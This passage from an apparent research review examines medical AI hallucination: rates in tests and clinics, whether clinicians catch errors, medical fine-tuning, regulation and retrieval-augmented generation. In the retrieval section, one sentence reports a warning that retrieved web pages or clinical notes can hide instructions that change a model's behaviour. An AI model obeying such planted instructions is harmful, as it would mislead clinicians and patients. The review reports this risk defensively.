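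They also tried other ways of collecting the recordings and scored the resulting models from 0 to 1 on how well they could plan actions. The resampled model scored 0.276 before it received any new data. Recordings chosen using the warning sign raised this to 0.325, and recordings of experts or of people playing raised it to 0.362. Random actions lowered it to 0.228, and recordings with no actions lowered it to 0.163, even though both made the predicted video more accurate. Each score is based on only three attempts per task, so small differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that new data help most when they come from the situations where people will use the model.

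Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is above all a problem of coverage, but one of their own comparisons suggests a qualification. Image encoders that other developers had trained on far larger general collections reproduced the unfamiliar tasks well without any footage of them. The best reached 36.6 decibels, which closed most of the gap between Hansen and Wang's encoder before it had seen the new recordings (17.3) and after (38.0).

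None of this work is clinical. A researcher can record 50 more runs of a simulated robot when needed, but a hospital can't create more cases of a rare disease or try a dangerous treatment to collect data. It can instead pool records with other hospitals or use knowledge from outside the records.

*EHRAdapt* (Goncalves, Liu and Ray, 2026) supplements patient records with outside medical knowledge. In its training records, from about 4 million patients in northern California, the most common type of event appeared about 87.6 million times and the median type only about 20 times. The system represents each type as the sum of two parts, one from the patient records and one from the event's written description, processed by a language model that has learned from medical vocabularies. It can therefore use what it learned about common infections to represent a rare infection with 20 entries and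 a similar description.

Removing the descriptions harmed predictions of rare events over ten times as much as predictions of the most frequent ones. Removing the part based on patient records made predictions worse overall but improved them for the rarest events, presumably because 20 examples are too few to learn from reliably. An average over all events would have hidden both effects. The experiment is good evidence that outside knowledge can partly compensate for sparse records, but only indirect evidence about hallucination, because it measured how well the system predicted the next event in a record, not whether a doctor would have believed its errors.

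### Do medical models hallucinate less?

Hospitals seem unlikely to reduce hallucination by choosing a model with additional training on medical text. In a comparison of 11 models on seven medical tasks, the seven general-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for the four medical models. The general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of one type with the other. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge. The researchers concluded that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability rather than from specialisation.

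The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, however. The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial system from Google, whereas medical models are often small and built from older general ones. A medical model may therefore perform poorly because the model it was built from was weak.

Matching models by size alone doesn't solve this problem. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four models of similar size hallucinated when answering medical questions. The three medical models, BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, had rates of 44.6%, 55.7% and 57.3%, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 20.8%. The medical models were built on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, which are all older than Llama 3.1.

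In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with the general models their developers started from. This is a fair test because the models in each pair had the same design and size and differed only in the additional medical training. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers, so the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

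| Questions about | Examples in the prompt | Comparisons | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Medical training made models worse more often than it made them better in all four settings. The most striking figure, 56.7%, is the least informative because it covers only three datasets, two of which test whether a model can work out what an abbreviation in a clinical note stands for. The researchers had to leave out the other datasets because their long notes did not fit into the prompt together with three examples.

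Some of the losses had little to do with medical knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose an answer letter, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions dropped from 34.8% to 14.6% and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9% when the prompt contained no examples. Many medical models had apparently become worse at giving an answer in the required form. *Med-HEAL* (2026) describes a similar problem with BioMistral, which had the lowest initial score of five models (48.1%) in a test based on discharge notes. When instructed to find mistakes in an answer, it often produced unrelated biomedical facts instead. A model that doesn't follow instructions is poorly suited to summarising a patient's record faithfully.

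Two of the ten models did much better than the rest on clinical notes when the prompt contained no examples. Clinical-Camel beat its base model on 87.5% of the datasets, Med42-v1 beat its base model on 75.0%, and neither lost on any. Both started from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their additional training included conversations, so they may have improved because they learned how to answer questions. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel no longer won on any dataset, though Med42-v1 still won on two of three.

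Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers, not how often models hallucinate. BioMistral was the only medical model they tested that consistently beat its general counterpart on medical knowledge questions, with and without examples in the prompt. Yet in Jung and Gonen's tests with invented medical terms, it fabricated explanations more often than its general counterpart did. Training on more medical text may have added to its knowledge but also made it more likely to answer when it had no facts to draw on.

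The best evidence in favour of medical training concerns Google's MedGemma. In Jung and Gonen's tests, it hallucinated about half as often as Gemma 3, the general model it was built on. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's own evaluations also found MedGemma substantially better on a range of medical benchmarks. Yet MedGemma was among the medical models that did badly in the 11-model comparison, which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. A model can improve on its predecessor and still be much worse than a larger competitor. A hospital choosing between finished products should therefore compare their hallucination rates directly, while a developer deciding whether to add medical text needs to compare the same model with and without it.

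Jeong and colleagues suggest that additional medical text often fails to help because general models may already have learned from much of it, since their developers collect text from all over the web. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model can damage its knowledge of old ones, as the experiments on new knowledge showed.

The physicians' finding about faulty reasoning is weaker evidence against the value of better data than it seems, because it covers only the hallucinations that remained. Suppose a model makes 100 errors from missing knowledge and 20 from bad reasoning. If better data eliminate 90 of the knowledge errors, reasoning accounts for 20 of the remaining 30, or 67%, even though the data prevented three-quarters of the original errors. A high share of reasoning errors does suggest that adding more facts would help less. Training on examples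 of sound reasoning might reduce those errors, but that requires a different kind of data from medical articles.

### What the law requires of data

Wu (2026) observes in *Data Optimization for LLMs* that researchers have no agreed definition of data quality, although they nearly always mean correctness. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader standard for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law. The data for training, validating and testing such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

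The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current timetable before relying on the original dates.

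The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, show how well the data represent the intended patients, and keep test data separate from training data. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have a practical reason to follow it because the agency reviews their applications.

Requirements that data be representative and correct address missing cases and false content, but unsupported content is harder to classify. None of the 286 statements that the students marked in the Boston summaries contradicted medical knowledge, and many were probably true, so a developer could argue that the dataset contained few errors. A regulator could reply that the dataset was incomplete, because the inputs lacked information that the doctors had used. Developers who build on someone else's general-purpose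 model usually can't inspect the data behind it. Neither Article 10 nor the FDA's draft sets a maximum hallucination rate, so documenting a dataset carefully is no substitute for counting the errors in the finished model's output.

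## How often do hallucinations occur in clinical use, and do clinicians notice them?

Published hallucination rates for medical AI range from about 1.5% to 90%, both because the models differ and because researchers count different things. Some researchers test models on prepared cases, while others review the output of systems that clinicians already use with patients. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* does not combine its sources' results into one figure, partly because they define and measure hallucination differently.

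### Tests on prepared cases

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, varying the instructions and the workflow. Two doctors compared each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The transcripts did not support 191 of the sentences (1.47%). The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

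Fabrications were the most common type of hallucination, accounting for 82 sentences. The researchers were more concerned about the 56 negations, which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. Most of the negations appeared in the patient's care plan, which colleagues may follow as an instruction.

GPT-4 also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions, so a hospital that counted only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors in these notes.

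The rate also depended heavily on how the researchers used the model. One experiment produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another produced 54 in 25 notes when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from each transcript, a step meant to improve precision. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. Those figures probably understate the set-ups' true rates, because they are the best of 18 attempts and the counts are small enough for chance to matter. Most of the researchers worked for the company whose product they were refining, and they tested only one model.

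### Sentences, notes and cases

The 1.47% sentence rate is a poor guide to how many notes contain an error, because that depends on how the errors are spread across notes. The 450 notes in this test had 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. If every sentence had the same independent 1.47% chance of being wrong, the share would be 1 − 0.9853^29, or 35%. If the errors had all been in a few notes, they could have fit in seven of average length, less than 2% of the total.

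The errors clustered to some extent, with 54 of them coming from a single experiment of 25 notes. At most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could contain a hallucination, assuming that every note in that experiment had at least one and that the other 137 hallucinations were all in separate notes. The exact share can't be calculated from the rate per sentence.

This matters when a hospital compares studies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries of real emergency visits contained a hallucination. That is almost 30 times the 1.47% found in the other test, but it is a percentage of summaries rather than sentences. If each of the 42 summaries had one false sentence and all 100 were as long as the notes in the other test, the rate per sentence would be 42 / 2,900, or 1.4%. The output in the two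 studies could therefore be equally reliable.

Some researchers count hallucinations per case instead. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps) had to diagnose simulated patients. It invented patient statements or measurement results 728 times, an average of 3.4 hallucinations per case, with at least one in 97.2% of cases. An agent has many more chances to invent something than a model that answers once, so the count per case will tend to rise with the number of steps.

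### Radiology images

Rates are much higher when general-purpose models interpret medical images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images, first without patient information and then with age, sex and symptoms. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it described a finding absent from the image or misidentified the type of scan or body part. By this definition, 1,875 of 2,520 answers (74.4%) were hallucinated, with rates ranging from 51.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI. The models got 17.3% of the diagnoses right.

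Nearly all of the hallucinations were invented findings. The models mistook the type of scan or the body part in only 4.6% of answers, and a doctor would easily spot such a mistake. Two radiologists also judged whether the findings a model described fit its diagnosis, even if the image didn't show them. The findings fit in 95.6% of Gemini's answers but only 50.6% of those from LLaVA, a smaller open model. Gemini invented findings less often than the other models, but the ones it did invent may have been harder to notice.

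Giving the models information about the patient reduced the hallucination rate from 81.4% to 67.4% and raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. Their explanations for these diagnoses often relied on the symptoms and not on anything in the image, so the text may have improved their guesses without improving their interpretation of the image.

The 74.4% is not a good estimate for current systems. The researchers used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, and developers have since replaced several of them. The models also worked from a single image, whereas a radiologist reads a whole scan. Von der Stück and colleagues report that two later models scored 76.0% and 75.0% on a radiology exam with many images, compared with 72.9% for the average human candidate. Exam questions are more structured than an open request for a diagnosis, so those scores don't show how often the newer models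 invent findings.

### Systems in use

The most detailed evidence from routine care comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its patient-record software that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Staff used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 responses and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate information in 50 of them (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%).

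In 14 of the 50, the model had misread an abbreviation or a drug name. For example, the clinics use "FGC" for "fair general condition", but GPT-4o interpreted it as "female genital circumcision". A clinician who had just typed the abbreviation would hardly have believed that, so under the FDA staff's definition it is an error but not a hallucination.

Another error would have been easier to believe. GPT-4o flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The air there is thinner, so healthy people can have readings that would look slightly low on the coast. The error may come from a gap in the training data. Most medical text comes from wealthy countries where few people live that high, so a model trained on it may learn the usual threshold but not the exception for altitude. Penda Health had not fine-tuned the model on data from Kenyan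 patients or given it Kenyan guidelines.

The example doesn't prove that the training data caused the error, however. GPT-4o may have learned how altitude affects oxygen readings but lacked the patient's location, or it may have had both facts and failed to combine them. A developer could test this by adding the clinic's altitude to the prompt. If the error disappeared, the problem would have been missing context rather than a gap in what the model had learned, and collecting more records from highland patients would be an expensive way to fix it. Only 8 of the 50 hallucinations involved misinterpreted measurements of any kind.

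A second study from routine care found a higher rate. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about IP Insights, a tool in Epic's record software that summarises patients' notes. The researchers split 671 summaries from seven hospitals into 40,452 small factual units and checked each one with an automated detector, which flagged 11.79% of the units. That is about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary.

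This figure is only as reliable as the detector. In a check on five summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. If disagreements were equally common in the other summaries, the true rate would range from about 9%, if all of them were false alarms, to about 15%, if all were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging a detector.

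The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, so a summary can be free of invented facts and still leave out something important. The summaries also varied when the tool repeated the same task. Of the 385 pairs the researchers compared, only 37.9% had the same meaning.

The 11.79% in these hospitals and the 3.4% in Kenya don't show that the Kenyan tool was more reliable, because the first is a share of small factual units and the second is a share of whole responses. If a Kenyan response contained 20 such units and 11.79% of them were wrong, nearly every response would have included an error, so the gap is probably larger than the two percentages suggest. But a program that compares each unit with the record is likely to flag minor discrepancies that a physician reviewing a page of advice would ignore.

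A third measure is the share of staff who have seen a hallucination. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of that group said the hallucinations were frequent. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure and smoking status. This share will rise the longer people use a tool, even if its error rate stays the same, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed.

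### Frequency and severity

Counting hallucinations gives an invented reference the same weight as an invented treatment. To distinguish errors by severity, Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontics questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an imaginary type of brace, so any detailed answer about it had to be false. The models had no web access.

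Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the others involved references that the researchers' software could not confirm. When the researchers excluded references for which the database search had merely failed, the overall rate dropped to 74.2%. Neither overall rate applies to ordinary use, because nearly half of the questions were trick questions.

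The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. Suppose model A gives references in every answer. In 95 of 100 answers at least one reference is untraceable, and in 10 the model recommends a treatment that doesn't exist. Model B seldom gives references and hallucinates in only 75 of 100 answers, but 15 of those recommend a nonexistent treatment. Ranking the models by how often they hallucinate puts model B first, although model A is less likely to harm a patient.

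In the audit, the five models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically important hallucinations ranged only from 10% to 16%. Allaf and Ozcan report that the two measures ranked the models differently, but no two models differed significantly in clinically important hallucinations after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The audit is good evidence that the large differences in overall rates did not produce similarly large differences in clinically important hallucinations, but it doesn't reliably show which model was safest. The researchers also chose the severity categories themselves, after their main analysis.

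Clinically important hallucinations tended to occur on the same questions for all five models. The correlation between models answering the same question was 0.83 for these errors but only 0.07 for hallucinations in general. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models always succeeded or failed together. If the pattern holds elsewhere, checking answers with a second model would catch few of the clinically important errors. Part of the high correlation comes from the scoring rules, because a hallucination could hardly count as clinically important unless the question was one of the 45 traps.

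Severity grades, like rates, are hard to compare between studies. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Kornblith reports an average potential harm score of 0.57 out of 7 across all types of error, with only three errors scoring 4 (potential for permanent harm) or more. An error that leads a doctor to order an unnecessary blood test would be major on Asgari's scale but trivial on Kornblith's.

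In Kenya, the physician panel judged potential harm separately from hallucination. It found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) and called 37 of them major. The panel found hallucinations in only 50 responses (3.4%), so at least 65 of the potentially harmful responses contained none. The usual problems were an unsuitable drug or a failure to consider an important diagnosis. Such advice can be plausible, so many of these responses would also count as hallucinations under the FDA staff's definition, and the rate would be higher than 3.4%. The panel also judged that 99% of responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, so at least 101 responses followed them and were still potentially harmful.

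These judgments are uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were debatable. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

### Do clinicians notice?

Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure how many clinicians miss, so they usually plant them. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes one such study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made a true claim, and the rest made a deliberately false one with a plausible explanation.

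The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. On average, they rated the true abstracts 3.15 for accuracy and the false ones 2.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were more willing to act on abstracts that they rated as accurate, precise and well structured, but the false abstracts scored about as well on these qualities as the true ones.

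If these proportions held in practice, the doctors' judgment would be a very inefficient filter. If 5 of every 100 abstracts were false, the doctors would reject about 2 of those 5, along with about 21 of the 95 true ones, and would still act on about 3 false abstracts. However, the study is small and measured only what doctors said they would do. It also used false claims written to be convincing, and models' own errors may be easier to spot.

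Detection was even lower in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. The group did no better when the stakes were higher. More experienced doctors might catch more, but in many hospitals junior doctors do much of the routine paperwork that AI tools now draft.

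Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, can lead clinicians to miss an error or to abandon a correct judgment because of it. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. Ashoo reports 90% accuracy for the first group and 76% for the second.

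About 70% of the participants consulted the model. If the errors affected only them, the loss of 14 percentage points across the whole group would mean a loss of about 20 points among those who read the advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not prevent the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't support Ashoo's conclusion that such training made no difference.

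Automation bias can occur without fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

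| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have revealed the value of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was only a category, with no explanation or persuasive prose. This supports applying the FDA staff's definition of hallucination to predictive models, since a category alone can evidently be plausible enough to mislead a specialist. According to the review, fluent language probably makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

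The mammogram figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study that did make this comparison, using a simulated diagnostic exercise with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline.

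Clinicians also missed computer errors before language models came into use. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

### Missed errors in real work

Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate automation bias because the errors are far more frequent than in real use. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product with that error rate. Records from actual care avoid this problem, but they make it harder to tell what clinicians were thinking.

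In Kenya, the final notes fully or partly reflected 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations (58%). The tool helped clinicians reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 cases (22%) where their first notes had raised a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful than beneficial guidance.

At least part of this difference may have a less alarming explanation, which is that some clinicians paid the tool too little attention rather than trusting it too much. The audit of the 37 major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, a clinician who ignored the tool would appear to have followed harmful advice. Following good advice required a change to the notes, and clinicians made no changes in 62% of consultations. Inattention would therefore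 make clinicians appear to follow harmful advice more often and good advice less often, although the outcome would be no better for a patient who received the wrong drug.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested human editing more directly in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, using the records of 100 admissions to a New York hospital. Each admission had two summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model built into the record system. Junior doctors studied the record for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve each summary, without knowing its source. Senior doctors compared the edited versions.

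The edited AI summaries were more complete than the edited physician summaries, but they still contained more confabulations. The confabulation ratings differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale. The junior doctors also changed less of the AI text (31.5%, against 44.8% of the physician text). They didn't know which summaries came from the model, so trust in machines is unlikely to be the main reason they left errors in. The errors probably looked right, or 3 minutes was too short to find them. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would not solve either problem.

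### Human review as a safeguard

Regulators and professional bodies rely heavily on human review. Ashoo quotes the US Federation of State Medical Boards, whose 2024 policy holds physicians accountable for any harm from the AI they use. The US exemption for decision-support software also depends on whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. Both are based on the assumption that a competent reviewer will find most of the errors.

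A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. At the Kenyan rate, 1,000 responses would include 34 with a hallucination. Reviewers who caught 15.8% of them would remove about 5 and leave 29. To leave no more than 10, they would have to catch 24 of the 34, or 71%. The two rates come from different settings, so this is an illustration, but a hospital could do the same calculation with its own figures.

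Hallucinations are probably harder to notice because they are rare. In the tests by Asgari and colleagues, there was about one major hallucination in every 155 sentences, or one every five to six notes. Their reviewers had the transcript in front of them and only had to check every sentence against it. A doctor at the end of a shift has other work to do and no transcript at hand. Even careful reviewers disagree, as the medical students who checked discharge summaries for Hegselmann and colleagues did, so published hallucination rates may leave out errors that nobody found.

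Ashoo describes three steps for verifying a medical answer. The doctor first checks that the references exist and contain the stated information, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last may require the doctor to work out the answer alone, which removes most of the reason for asking a model. Review is therefore a better safeguard for output that someone can compare with a short source than for advice that draws on many studies.

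Displaying a model's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also notes that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check.

Rejecting all AI advice would not necessarily make patients safer. The Kenyan clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns in 37% of consultations, far more often than the tool gave potentially harmful advice. In 362 consultations, they continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had offered helpful guidance. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every hallucination but also discards every useful correction. Hospitals should therefore measure both how many planted errors their staff catch and how much good advice they discard, using the same staff, time limits and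 type of output as in practice.

If clinicians' review doesn't reduce the risk enough, a hospital can stop using the model for that part of the task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan that drafted notes for nurses changing shifts. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told it to use only the information provided and required nurses to check and confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. The model still summarises written reports, but the software now copies temperature and other vital signs directly from the patient's record.

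## How far do retrieval, reasoning and fact-checking help?

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't change its training data, but it can change what happens when someone asks a question. The model can look up documents or write out its reasoning before it answers, or a second program can check its claims against a database.

### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Developers of medical assistants and legal research tools use it because the documents may supply facts the model never learned. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) built such a system around the German guideline on oral cavity cancer and published the details of each step in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*.

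A program first split the 156-page guideline into passages of about 400 tokens. Each passage repeated the last 64 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary would appear whole in at least one passage. If a recommendation and an important exception to it are a page apart, the search may still find the recommendation and miss the exception.

Next, the system ran two searches for each question. One used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other looked for matching words, which works better for exact terms such as drug names. To combine the two rankings, the system gave each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each search and added the two scores. A passage that came third in both searches scored 2/63, or 0.0317. It ranked above a passage that came first in one search and tenth in the other,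 which scored 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. Another model then compared the question with each of the top 20 passages and kept the best five.

Searches can fail because medical language is ambiguous. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. In the German system, the five passages returned by the search included the correct section of the guideline 92% of the time.

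The model then received the question with the five passages. It can still misread or ignore a passage, fill a gap with something from its training, or rely too heavily on the passages. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports that the developers of MMed-RAG, which retrieves text to help a model interpret medical images, reduced its rate of over-reliance on the retrieved text from 43% to 8%.

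Finally, the model cited the chapter or recommendation it had used. Vollmer and colleagues measured how often answers cited a place in the passages the model had received, and the rate ranged from 51% for Qwen3 to 89% for GPT-5. Even a citation to one of these passages may not support the sentence it is attached to, so a doctor still has to read the passage.

### The documents have defects too

Retrieval moves much of the data-quality problem from the training data to the document collection. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a systematic review, reports that retrieval systems have difficulty finding relevant information on rare conditions. Retrieval may therefore help least with these conditions, which are often the ones that the training data cover worst.

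The collection can also contain false or malicious text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that web pages or clinical notes can contain hidden instructions that change how a model behaves when it retrieves them. It describes this risk as often more pressing than misinformation planted in training data, and recommends checking where retrieved content comes from.

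Outdated documents are a more ordinary problem. The German guideline dates from March 2021, so a model that follows it perfectly will still give the wrong advice wherever the recommendations have since changed.

Retrieved passages can mislead even when they are accurate and current. Basu and Huynh cite a warning that retrieval systems may reinforce patients' misconceptions. For example, a patient who fears a drug may ask only about its side effects and receive a correct list that doesn't mention what the drug prevents.

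Still, a document collection is much easier to correct than training data. A hospital can have a specialist read a 156-page guideline and can replace the file the day a new edition appears. The correction takes effect without retraining.

### A comparison of different models

Vollmer and colleagues first compared six systems in late 2025. Each system answered 50 questions about the guideline three times, and three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery rated its 150 answers. One system was a customised version of ChatGPT that used GPT-5 and could search the guideline. It hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers, compared with 1.3% for Mistral Small 3.2, the best model without retrieval. But it cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, compared with 9.3% for Mistral, and was more accurate, with an average rating of 3.80 out of 5 against 2.63.

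GPT-5 and Mistral come from different companies and differ in their training, so comparing them can't show that retrieval makes a model more useful but also more prone to hallucination. The gap of six percentage points could be due to any of these differences, and it amounts to only 11 answers against 2.

How the raters counted hallucinations may also have contributed. They treated an invented citation as a hallucination, so a system that cites the guideline in nine answers out of ten has more opportunities to hallucinate than one that rarely cites it. A model can also avoid hallucinating by being vague. An answer that omits the main recommendation gets a low accuracy rating but may contain no false statements.

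The raters weren't told which system had written each answer, but the citations were a strong hint. In a later round, Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations and asked the raters to guess whether each answer came from a model with access to the guideline. The raters guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues now treat the first comparison as descriptive and base their conclusions on a second experiment.

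### The same models with and without retrieval

In the second experiment, in July 2026, five models answered the 50 questions both with and without retrieval. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers against reference answers from the guideline. It was not told which model had written an answer or whether that model had used retrieval, and the citations were again removed.

| Model | Hallucination rate without retrieval | With retrieval | Accuracy without retrieval (1 to 5) | With retrieval |
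|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |

Retrieval cut the overall hallucination rate from 42% of answers to 4%. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst models from 0.78 points to 0.14. The gains in accuracy for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance.

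Mistral's rate without retrieval was 1.3% in the first comparison and 36% in the second. The model and questions were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how the judges counted. The human raters' standards also shifted between rounds. They gave the customised ChatGPT an average accuracy of 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 in the second, for the same answers with the citations removed. The 7.3% and the 4% therefore can't be compared.

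Claude, used as an AI judge, flagged hallucinations about as often as the human raters did (18.2% of answers against 16.5%), but Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may share the raters' bias in favour of answers based on retrieval. The tendency of AI judges to favour long answers can't explain the reduction in hallucination, because retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264. Shorter answers have less room for false statements, but the reduction remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

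A more serious limitation is that the questions and reference answers came from the same guideline that the system searched. Every question therefore had an answer in the collection, which won't be true in a clinic. The test also couldn't detect outdated advice. A model might have been marked wrong for correctly describing a newer recommendation that contradicted the guideline, and would have been marked right for repeating the old one.

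Two smaller tests gave similar results. On 25 new questions about the same guideline, the hallucination rate fell from 32% to 1%. On 20 questions about a guideline for a type of jaw necrosis, it fell from 40% to 4%. These tests support the finding for other questions of the same kind, but not for questions whose answers aren't in the documents.

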